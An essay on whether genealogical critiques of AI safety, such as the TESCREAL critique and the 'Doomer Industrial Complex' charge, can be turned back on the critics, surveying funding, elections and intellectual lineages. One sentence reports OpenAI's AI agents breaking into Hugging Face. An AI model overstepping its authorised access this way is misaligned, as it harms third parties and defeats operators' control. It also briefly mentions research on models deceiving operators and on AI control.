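# Whether genealogical critiques of AI safety also debunk its critics

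## What genealogical critiques of AI safety claim, and three ways of turning them round

A genealogical critique casts doubt on a belief by tracing its origins. These may be historical, as when a critic derives a modern doctrine from a disgraced older one, or they may lie in money, career and class. Philosophers call this reasoning a genealogical debunking argument. It concludes from how a belief arose that the belief is unjustified, or deserves less trust than it gets. Philosophers have made such arguments against beliefs about morality, religion, mathematics and colour. In the 2020s a number of scholars, journalists and politicians made them against the belief that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. People who hold that belief often reply that their critics have intellectual ancestors, funders and interests too. This reply takes several forms,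 and how much it proves depends on the form and on the critique it answers.

Four camps take part in the dispute. The AI safety camp is made up of people and organisations chiefly concerned with catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. The AI ethics camp is made up of scholars and advocates chiefly concerned with present harms such as discrimination, labour exploitation and concentrated power. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin advocacy group, complains in a position paper that talk of human survival seems neutral but draws attention away from immediate harms. Skeptics doubt that AI is, or soon will be, capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk. Industry optimists are company leaders, investors and their allies who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks and oppose most regulation. These labels are rough. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out that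 the ethics and safety camps overlap, disagree internally and support many of the same policies. It traces much of the dispute between them to the factual question of how likely people are to build AI systems they cannot control.

### The critique from lineage

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published the best-known historical critique, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that a cluster of seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL, drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do roughly any intellectual task that a person can. Transhumanists hope to re-engineer human beings into something better. Extropianism was the first organised libertarian form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect a sudden leap in machine intelligence, and cosmists look forward to minds merging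 with technology and spreading through space. Rationalists, whose community grew up around the website LessWrong, try to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

Jaiswal (2025) sets out the argument in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The argument begins with the eugenics of Francis Galton and his successors, who wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In the 1990s genetic engineering made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres regard this as a second wave of the same movement. Transhumanism links the two periods because twentieth-century eugenicists developed it. Torres had already cited Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962,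 in a magazine essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). The remaining ideologies grew out of transhumanism or alongside it, and many of the same people are involved in several of them.

Gebru and Torres add features that the seven share today. Each promises a utopia and warns of an apocalypse. They find discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ throughout the community, and they stress its members' wealth and influence. They then link the seven to AGI, largely by tracing who met and funded whom. In a typical example from Torres's later essay *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Rationalism and became the most prominent person warning of extinction, co-founded the Singularity Summit, a conference through which the AI company DeepMind got its first funding, from the investor Peter Thiel.

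Gebru and Torres conclude that these ideologies drive the AGI race, even though many people working on AGI do not hold them, and that the race harms people now. They recommend that researchers instead build well-defined systems with a stated scope. Their main reason is about engineering: testers need to know what a system is for before they can decide what it should and should not do, and nobody can write that list for a machine meant to do everything. The strength of this argument does not depend on what the field's founders believed.

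So the paper relies less on the history than its reputation suggests, and its case against AGI doesn't depend on extinction being impossible. When Gebru and Torres discuss extinction, they mostly describe how talk of it helps companies. A firm that presents AGI as a safety problem can call itself a safety organisation while it ships unsafe products and escapes blame for them. Companies could benefit in this way whether or not the danger is real.

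Bristow and colleagues report that some in the AI ethics camp draw the stronger conclusion that this ancestry undermines the intellectual legitimacy of work on catastrophic risk. Torres's own position is hard to determine. In the later essay, Torres presents TESCREAL as "a term of intellectual history" and as a descriptive claim, but concedes having introduced it with Gebru for people they both regard as racist, sexist and dangerous. A historian can describe a movement while condemning it, but readers still have to ask whether the description is accurate and whether it gives any reason to doubt the movement's claims about AI.

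Silva and Oduro (2026) provide a recent example of the step from history to distrust. In *Whose Safety?*, they used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Citing Gebru and Torres, they conclude that this omission follows from the field's intellectual roots. But part of the result follows from their definitions. They gave each paper a single main class and put research on discrimination under ethics, so a paper centred on racial harm would hardly ever count as a safety paper. The near-absence of even passing mentions is stronger evidence that the field neglects race, but eugenic ancestry is only one possible explanation for it. Bristow and colleagues trace AI safety and AI ethics to different academic disciplines that have often had little to do with each other, which could also explain the 

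omission in a more ordinary way.

I expect the lineage critique to bear more on the safety camp's values than on its forecasts. Torres argued in a 2023 essay that longtermists dread an AI apocalypse above all because it would prevent trillions of future lives. If so, longtermism explains why they think an apocalypse would be so bad, but not why they think it is likely. Someone who cares only about people now alive also has enough reason to worry about a machine that might kill them all.

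### The critique from money

The other main critique concerns AI safety's funding rather than the history of its ideas. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) describes the charge in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money, over a billion dollars by her count, to a few donors in effective altruism. As evidence that the money had influenced public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. Open Philanthropy, the largest of the funders, replied that it expected great benefits from AI and supported nonpartisan work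 on the risks.

By September 2026 the charge had become close to official messaging. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the Pentagon official Emil Michael called the movement's ideology dangerous. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) interpreted these attacks as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

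The critiques differ in whom they blame. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, attributed the warnings to Anthropic's allies. A week later Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described an effort to make Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the face of "doomerism". Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, philanthropies subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators. At the end of October Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown.

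A donor acting on conviction and a company seeking an advantage are different kinds of cause, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Still, the versions share a skeleton:

1. A few rich donors, or companies with something to gain, paid for much of the research, advocacy and journalism that warns of catastrophe from AI.
2. People believe in the danger because of that spending.
3. Beliefs with such a cause deserve no trust.
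4. So the belief that AI could be catastrophic deserves no trust.

The funding map supports the first premise. The poll gives the second only weak support, since China and the United States differ in many ways besides American philanthropic spending. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears were about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the donors paid to warn about. His objection is weaker now that a Politico poll, cited by Nolan and Forlini in September 2026, has found that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But that poll does not show what persuaded them, and anti-AI sentiment appears to have grown during the campaign against the "doomers".

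People who make this argument rarely state the third premise, but without it the conclusion does not follow from a list of donors. Stated this broadly, the premise would also discredit whatever people learned from a well-funded public-health campaign, so a defender of the argument has to say what is wrong with this money in particular.

### Debunking a belief and refuting it

Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, give an example of an argument from origins at its best. Nysha believes there are monarch butterflies in Namibia because she read it in a book. She then learns that the author had never been to Namibia, read anything about it or spoken to anyone who had been there, and made the contents up to publish a book. Nysha should give up her belief, even though she has learned nothing about butterflies and the author may well have been right by luck.

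Nysha has acquired an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. Refuting the belief would take evidence such as a thorough survey of Namibian insects that found no monarchs. Korman and Locke think the problem is a missing explanatory connection. Nothing about Namibia helps to explain why the book says what it says, or therefore why Nysha believes it. They add that an undercutting defeater works against a belief on its current grounds. If Nysha also had a reliable field guide that listed monarchs in Namibia, she could go on believing.

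The standard form of a debunking argument follows from this. A person believes something because of a certain process. That process has no suitable connection with whether the belief is true. So the belief is unjustified, unless the person has other good grounds for it. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which the money critique tends to leave out. The author in the example had no contact with Namibia, but a researcher on a billionaire's grant may have plenty of contact with AI systems. The grant may determine which questions the researcher asks, and perhaps which answers get publicity, but the test results still depend on how the systems behave. To make the cases alike, a critic would have to show that the funded work would have raised the same alarm however the systems behaved.

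The other-grounds clause matters just as much. Someone who fears AI only because of a newspaper article, and then learns that an interested party paid for the article, is in something like Nysha's position. Someone who has gone through the technical evidence has other grounds for the fear. The same discovery about funding can therefore weaken one person's belief without weakening another person's belief in the same thing.

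Seen this way, Adelstein's main answer to Sacks is half right. Adelstein said that the agreement of some wealthy people that the risk is serious "isn't an argument against it." That is correct, since a donor's wealth has no bearing on whether AI is safe. But a careful version of the money critique tries to undermine people's reasons for thinking AI dangerous, without trying to prove that it is safe, and that needs a separate answer.

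### Three replies

"You have origins and interests too" can express at least three different replies.

The simplest way to turn the critique round is to charge the critic with inconsistency, or tu quoque (Latin for "you too"). A defender of AI safety might say that Sacks, who has ties to the venture capital industry, is badly placed to complain about money from interested parties. If the charge succeeds, it shows that Sacks holds others to a standard he does not apply to himself. But all the premises of his argument could still be true, and someone with no investments could make the same argument.

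A parity argument holds that a premise used against one belief applies equally to another, so either both beliefs are discredited or neither is. It doesn't depend on who makes it. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces what Gebru and Torres say to early and mid-twentieth-century theological and ideological writing. A reader who rejects longtermism for its ancestry would have to explain why the ancestry of Gebru and Torres's views doesn't count against those views too. The argument succeeds only if the two histories are alike in the respect that is supposed to be discrediting. Even then, it doesn't establish whether both beliefs are discredited or neither is. The safety camp hopes for the latter, but a critic can accept the former, distrust everyone's inherited opinions about AI, and ask for evidence.

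The remaining reply is that the critique undermines itself. If people accept that beliefs spread by interested money deserve no trust because interested investors and officials spread that idea, then the idea fails its own test. This reply would reach further than the others if it succeeded, because nobody could use the third premise of the money argument as stated, against anyone, and there would be no need to compare the two camps' funding. The safety camp would also lose an argument, since it could no longer use the premise to dismiss the optimism of people who profit from AI. The critic's obvious response is to narrow the premise, for example to money that would have spread the belief whether or not it was true. Anyone making the reply would then have to show that the narrower premise also undermines itself.

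People easily confuse these three replies. The usual mistake is to show that a critic is inconsistent and then proceed as though this vindicated the fear of AI, which none of the three replies could do.

### Critics who are also targets

It also matters which critic the argument is turned against. Gebru and Torres include people who build and promote AI in the bundle, along with those who fear it. Jaiswal lists Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen among its influential figures, next to Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, quotes Torres as saying that the visions of the future held by effective altruists and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, are "more or less identical." Who belongs in the bundle is a little uncertain. In 2023 Torres counted anyone linked to more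 than one of the ideologies; in the later essay, Torres requires a wish to create a posthuman species and says that Gebru may see it differently.

Critics of AI safety are therefore in very different positions. Andreessen thinks the chance of doom is very low, but he is also a target of the lineage critique, and for a while his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList". Anyone who replies that his ideas have the same ancestors as AI safety can use the genealogy that Gebru and Torres give. That reply can't be used against Gebru and Torres themselves, so someone who wants to turn the critique on them has to trace their ideas to different ancestors.

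The shared ancestry also makes it hard to debunk the fear of AI by lineage alone. Torres sees only one significant difference between Yudkowsky, who wants AGI research stopped for now, and the accelerationist Gil Verdon: Yudkowsky insists that a superintelligent machine must share human values. That difference may be ideologically small, but it accounts for their whole disagreement about whether to build the machine now. By Torres's own account, the same ancestry produced Yudkowsky's conviction that AGI built under present conditions would kill everyone and Andreessen's conviction that it almost certainly would not. If the ancestry undercuts the first belief, it should undercut the second as well, and it cannot be used to determine which is nearer the truth.

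## The case that money and interests stand behind every camp

A critique based on financial interests is easier to turn back on AI safety's critics than one based on intellectual ancestry, because all of them have to earn a living but only some share AI safety's intellectual ancestors. The reply to Sacks and his allies is that rich donors and interested companies have paid to spread both the fear of AI and the case against it, so if the funding discredits one belief, it also discredits the other.

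Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) gives the fullest version of this reply, supported by data he gathered. Johnston runs the Midas Project, a small group that campaigns to hold AI companies to account, and published the study in its outlet, Model Republic.

### The September backlash

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a thread warning about AI. Within weeks it had 173 million views, and many lawmakers were calling for regulation. Almost at once, many accounts on Twitter (now X) began attacking people who warn about AI, and Johnston tried to find out who they were.

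He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were promoting the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (which measures what AI models can do), and claiming that existing liability law could replace regulation. Versions of all nine had circulated for a long time, and posts making each one increased sharply right after Coxon resigned.

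Johnston found that much of the volume came from accounts with ties to the AI industry, the White House or both. They included the accounts of the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and three pro-industry advocacy groups (Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future). These accounts had been telling people to follow the money behind AI safety. Johnston examined the money behind the accounts themselves and concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets."

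He grants that many well-funded groups are trying hard to get their message about AI to the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism, including those in the safety camp. But he argues that a reader who distrusts the warnings because of who paid for them should distrust the backlash for the same reason.

He also concedes that some of the heaviest posters have no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele, Mike Adams and, on the left, Jim Stewartson, who dismisses safety fears as industry hype. This concession weakens the argument, because someone who accepts that money from interested parties taints a belief can stop trusting Andreessen Horowitz and still listen to Stewartson. For the argument to apply to Stewartson, it would have to identify an interest other than industry money.

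Johnston chose the accounts in his study because they were pushing the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism of AI safety came from people with a stake in AI. The sudden rise after a viral resignation could have come from a coordinated campaign, but also from many annoyed people reading the same thread. The data are much stronger evidence that interested parties were among the loudest voices than that they were acting together.

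In November Philip Dowdell reported firmer evidence of payment in Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*. He followed the shortened links in influencers' posts. A typical link sent readers through a tracking address, which contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, before they reached the promoted article. Many of the links ended on pages whose web addresses named Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks, sign-ups and donations. Dowdell counted at least two dozen campaigns about AI and more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money for them. Most of the posts gave no sign of sponsorship. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Most of the others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China, or opposed regulation.

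It is less certain who was paying Urban Legend. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Dowdell inferred that other campaigns were linked to Innovation Council Action, partly because the influencers were promoting articles by its senior policy adviser. Urban Legend has a wide range of clients, and most of its campaigns had nothing to do with AI.

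Safety groups also work with influencers. TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarised a Washington Post investigation into how ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation work with content creators to warn about superintelligence. Model Republic's main complaint, however, is about concealment rather than the use of influencers itself.

### The safety camp's donors

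Estimates of the money behind AI safety vary widely, mostly because they include different things. Weiss-Blatt's total was over $1 billion when Sacks cited it and has since reached $2.879 billion. Fortune (2025) named the donors at the centre of her map: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

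Weiss-Blatt's total mixes research with persuasion. It covers efforts to study existential risk as well as efforts to reduce it, so it includes both laboratory tests of whether a model deceives its operators and campaigns for a moratorium. Only the campaigns are meant to change public opinion, which is what Sacks was complaining about. Because Weiss-Blatt mapped a single camp, her total also leaves out whatever AI companies and their investors spend on the opposite case, so readers can't tell from it alone whether the amount is large.

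The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported much bigger sums. It said a network of donors around Moskovitz's foundation had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The New York Post used the figures as evidence that "doomers" were spending a fortune. A blog post, *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, called the Post's treatment deceptive. The figures give grounds for the complaint. By the same account, about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the $5.9 billion, went to candidates, political groups that hide their donors, and AI safety organisations. The foundation is also a major donor to global health and farm animal welfare. The Post's article quoted Nathan Leamer on how little the doomers care about the consequences of their campaign. Leamer is the executive director of Build American AI, so his job depends on the other side's money.

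The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put Tallinn's expected giving in that year's round at $34.92 million, on the advice of twelve recommenders. Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI called in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Moskovitz's money thus supports both people who warn about AI and people who investigate its failures.

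Some of the money reaches journalists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms and helps pay for them. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* counted four such fellows at Time over several years and others at Bloomberg, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and The Information. Semafor had also taken a fellow, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing the fellow's work. The fellows have complete editorial independence. In October 2026, Tarbell promised $10 million by the end of 2027 for newsrooms and other reporting projects (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).

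### The Anthropic stake

Several of these donors also own, or have owned, part of the industry they worry about. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on Substack, notes that Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Moskovitz invested in the same round. Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates how well AI companies manage risk, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. The essay acknowledges that SaferAI has issued three downgrades, which suggests its ratings are not simply favorable. The essay objects to the arrangement itself, which in the drug industry would have to be disclosed however harsh the ratings were.

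People also move between the two worlds. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, described leaving the foundation, where he had led a team investigating how soon powerful AI might arrive and how bad it might be, for a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, noted that Coefficient Giving has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

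The sums grew when Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that the listing had made many employees with effective-altruist sympathies billionaires and multimillionaires. In August, Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, had expected AI listings to bring the movement tens of billions in gifts. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, projected about $40 billion a year in new giving if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. His figure covers all American philanthropy, so it shouldn't be counted as money for AI safety. Stan still reasonably worried, based on that figure, that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Groups waiting for the proceeds of donated shares gain when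 the price rises, even though the donors gain nothing personally from those shares.

Sacks thinks the donors' money makes people too frightened of AI. But a shareholder in Anthropic loses money if governments halt AI development, and so has a reason to prefer milder warnings and remedies. Connor Williams makes this opposite charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine with many contributors who are themselves worried about advanced AI. He argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Sacks and Williams can agree on who gave what to whom, yet Sacks concludes that effective altruists are too hostile to AI and Williams that they are not hostile enough.

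The same ties can attract both suspicions at once. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) described a company valued at $1 trillion that was losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Those allies think Anthropic has sided with the industry, while the administration's supporters treat it as the leader of the doomers.

### The optimists and the 2026 elections

Industry optimists have the most obvious financial interest of any camp. Venture capitalists and executives own shares in AI companies, and Nvidia sells those companies chips. Regulation that slows AI could cost all of them money. This interest is easiest to see in the 2026 midterm elections, because American law made many donors report what they gave, though much of it never shows up as a donation.

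The optimists spent mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) lists its largest donors as Andreessen and Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who together gave another $25 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants binding rules for the most advanced AI, and Dario Amodei and some Anthropic researchers gave to the nonprofit's super PACs. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin 2026) covers the contest up to mid-October.

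| Amount | What it counts | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | Leading the Future's funds at its launch | August 2025 | Hashim and Irwin |
| $28.4 million | Spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates | 16 October 2026 | Hashim and Irwin |
| $27.9 million | Independent spending on candidates by super PACs on the optimists' side | 6 November 2026 | Gage |
| $48 million | Spending on races by AI safety groups and individual donors | 14 October 2026 | Curi |
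| $44.4 million | Independent spending on candidates by safety and populist super PACs | 6 November 2026 | Gage |
| $40 million | Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | 6 November 2026 | Gage |

These rows can't be added together, because Anthropic's gift may have paid for some of the spending in the rows above it, and Curi's total, unlike Gage's, includes donations from individuals. Reported figures can differ even for a single race. In the South Carolina Senate contest, official filings show $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham, while press reports put the amount at $4.8 million.

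Still, the industry's money has not overwhelmed everyone else's, contrary to a common picture of the dispute. Leading the Future started with more money than its opponents but spent less. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million after a revolt by OpenAI's staff, and another donor, the investor Ron Conway, reportedly regretted donating. The group spent the most, $8.2 million, opposing Alex Bores, a New York Democrat. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

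The other side's $44.4 million is not all safety money, either. Gage separates the safety camp from a faction she calls AI Populists, which includes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. These groups object to who controls AI rather than to the technology, and they draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Guardrails Alliance alone had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. Treating the whole sum as money spent to spread fear of extinction would repeat the New York Post's mistake.

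The elections do offer good evidence for the parity argument, since both coalitions took tens of millions of dollars from people who make or invest in AI. They also show that "the AI industry" is too broad a term to describe a single interest. Anthropic funded one side, OpenAI's president funded the other, and some OpenAI employees gave money to oppose what their president was funding.

### The ethics camp's foundations

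Gage found no election spending by the AI ethics camp, which gets most of its money from foundations and universities. In 2025 the MacArthur Foundation announced Humanity AI, a promise by ten foundations to spend $500 million over five years so that people have a stake in the future of AI. The ten include the Ford Foundation, the Kapor Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and the Omidyar Network.

The pledge is large enough to disprove any account in which lavishly funded doomers face critics without resources. But its purpose is broad, and most of what it covers has no bearing on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The foundations' five priorities are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. A grant to protect musicians from copying would count towards the total, as would a grant to hold the makers of driverless cars to higher safety standards,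 which many people in the safety camp would welcome. Counting all $500 million as money against AI safety would overstate the ethics camp's budget, much as Weiss-Blatt's map overstates its opponents' budget.

DAIR is a closer match for the argument because its founder, Gebru, co-wrote the TESCREAL critique. It started in December 2021 with $3.7 million from donors including MacArthur, Ford and the Kapor Center. All three, or organisations closely related to them, also appear in Humanity AI. A critic mapping the funding of AI ethics could therefore do what Weiss-Blatt did and show a small circle of donors behind several organisations that agree with each other. The map would also include technology fortunes. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, Mitch Kapor founded the software company Lotus, and the Packard money in Humanity AI comes from Hewlett-Packard.

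Attention and grants are limited, and an institute that studies AI's present harms may lose both if the public comes to care mainly about future ones. The safety camp has the same worry about its own share. The institute's interest is indirect, since a foundation that pays for work on discrimination doesn't obviously need its grantees to think extinction unlikely.

Technology companies have also paid for academic work on AI ethics, and suspicion of that funding predates the current dispute. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities to tobacco companies' past funding of scientists. At four major universities, they found that more than half of the computer science faculty whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies at some point. They argued that such funding helps a company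 look responsible, influence which questions researchers ask, and find academics receptive to its views.

Their count covers computer scientists in general and includes people whose corporate funding came long ago, so it is weak evidence of how much the ethics camp depends on companies now. Still, it shows why we can't simply contrast bought safety researchers with independent ethicists. A company might welcome research on making its hiring software fairer but dislike research on whether anyone should sell such software. An AI ethics scholar who takes the company's money then faces the same question about choice of topic as a safety researcher funded by a billionaire.

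Other critics depend on subscriptions. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, warned that the listing would send billions of dollars to a dangerous movement, and asked for 97 more paying subscribers to cover the year's bills. Shultz's newsletter also relies on its readers. These sums are tiny next to a $25 million donation, but writers who depend on subscriptions have a reason not to disappoint their subscribers, and an audience that came for attacks on effective altruism may not pay for a defence of it. The parity argument requires only the premise that the critics have interests too, which is true. Whether these differences of scale and kind defeat the argument is a separate question.

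### What skeptics stand to gain

People who doubt that AI will become capable enough to be dangerous have no equivalent of Coefficient Giving or Leading the Future, but they do have more personal interests. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years and has dismissed fears of extinction, left in 2025 to start a company on the premise that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. If investors come to believe that language models are enough, his company becomes harder to fund. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna sold *The AI Con* in the same year that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sold *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Professional standing gives people a stake even when no money is involved. A scientist who has said for twenty years that thinking machines are near, or that they are far off, will find it embarrassing to be wrong.

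The more serious charge against skepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, is that companies could use it to resist regulation. Seth Baum made this charge in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). Baum thought that the skepticism of the time was mostly honest intellectual debate, but that if concern about superintelligence led to regulation, large corporations would have a strong profit motive to play the concern down. The tobacco industry had already delayed regulation without proving that cigarettes were safe, by keeping people in doubt about whether they were dangerous.

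Baum expected the method to work well for superintelligence, particularly because the subject is inherently uncertain, since nobody has built one yet, and because there are many real skeptics. A company therefore doesn't need to invent doubts or hire people to voice them, because it can amplify experts who sincerely hold them.

This gives the parity argument a more careful form than the charge that critics are paid for their views. Stewartson may have no connection to the industry, and a super PAC may still gain when his posts spread. The super PAC's interest then explains why so many people heard his doubt, not why he has it. Johnston's data fit Baum's expectation fairly well, since industry-linked accounts and unconnected commentators posted the same arguments in the same weeks. The argument also applies to AI safety researchers, who may sincerely fear AI for good technical reasons while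 Coefficient Giving's grants help explain why the fear reaches newspapers. Baum had a position to protect too, since he directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies the dangers that the skeptics doubt.

### Who pays the people keeping count

Almost everyone who has compiled these figures belongs to one of the camps. Johnston's Midas Project, for example, campaigns against AI companies on safety. On Manifund, a website where small projects seek donors, Ryan Kidd, who helps run a training programme for AI safety researchers, asked Johnston how much funding the group had. Johnston answered that it had about $50,000. He also wrote there that without signs of clear impact the group would consider winding down or changing direction. That was an honest thing to tell donors, but the need to show impact also gives the group a reason to find something worth reporting.

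Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, a publication on AI politics that belongs to the Tarbell Center. Transformer says that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that its funders have no part in choosing or reviewing stories. According to Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, Tarbell's other donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. Hashim and Irwin also mention that Transformer's own reporting reportedly helped stir up the revolt at OpenAI that cost Leading the Future its $25 million.

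Gage runs Higher Ground Institute, the nonprofit sister of a firm that invests in campaign technology for progressives. Her spending totals come from Transformer's tracker, so two of the main accounts of the 2026 campaign money rely on one publication that a safety donor funds. On the other side, Weiss-Blatt publishes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, whose title commits her to a view of what she is mapping.

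Readers can trust the election totals despite the parity argument, because Transformer takes them from Federal Election Commission filings, which anyone who suspects Coefficient Giving of skewing the numbers can look up. Gage also includes a caution that a partisan would have been tempted to leave out. All ten candidates whom the two populist groups targeted in the general election lost, but most of them were Republicans in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats, so she warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the Democratic wave's. The interests of whoever does the counting matter more where readers can't check the work, as when Johnston decides which accounts belong to the backlash or Weiss-Blatt decides which grants belong on the map.

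### Motive and opportunity

Even allowing for the different things the figures combine, the evidence supports the factual premise of the parity argument. Some people in every camp gain money, attention or reputation if others accept their view of AI, and most camps have donors who can help spread that view.

It would not establish that money changed anyone's belief. Tallinn was funding work on existential risk years before Anthropic existed, so his shares in the company can't have first convinced him, though they may have influenced him since. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active among New York's effective altruists, told Curi that he began giving to candidates after he saw Leading the Future raising money, because he feared that politicians would be too frightened of it to speak. He already held his belief about AI, and the other side's spending prompted him to donate.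 The records of his gift would look the same if someone had paid him to hold that belief.

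## The case from lineage against the TESCREAL critique and its authors

Funding records rarely show where a belief began, so some opponents of the TESCREAL critique examine the earlier ideas and careers behind it. Writers with very different politics have proposed intellectual ancestors for Gebru and Torres.

### Rival family trees

The most elaborate counter-genealogy may be a joke. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* assigns the critics their own bundle of twenty-three components, called R9PRESENTATIONALism. In this history, Catholic and royalist Anglican writers began the tradition with polemics against Calvinism. Romantic reactionaries took it up in the nineteenth century, it moved from right to left after the Second World War and 1968, and environmental and anti-globalisation activists gave it its modern form in the 1990s. When readers asked whether this was satire, the author replied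 that Gebru and Torres mostly draw on ideas that rest on religious assumptions, perhaps without knowing it. One reader answered that Calvin would have been far more scathing about effective altruism than either of them.

The post cites no sources, so it is weak as history but more useful as a test of method. If a patient writer can connect almost any living opponent to a quarrel four centuries old, the connection doesn't count against anyone. Gebru and Torres can reply that their own chain is shorter and that individual people link its parts. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation between them in 2023, Torres says they coined the acronym because listing everyone's affiliations had become unmanageable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, anticipates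 a singularity, is close to the cosmist Ben Goertzel and helped to found longtermism. Nobody has found a comparable figure linking Gebru to the royalist Anglicans.

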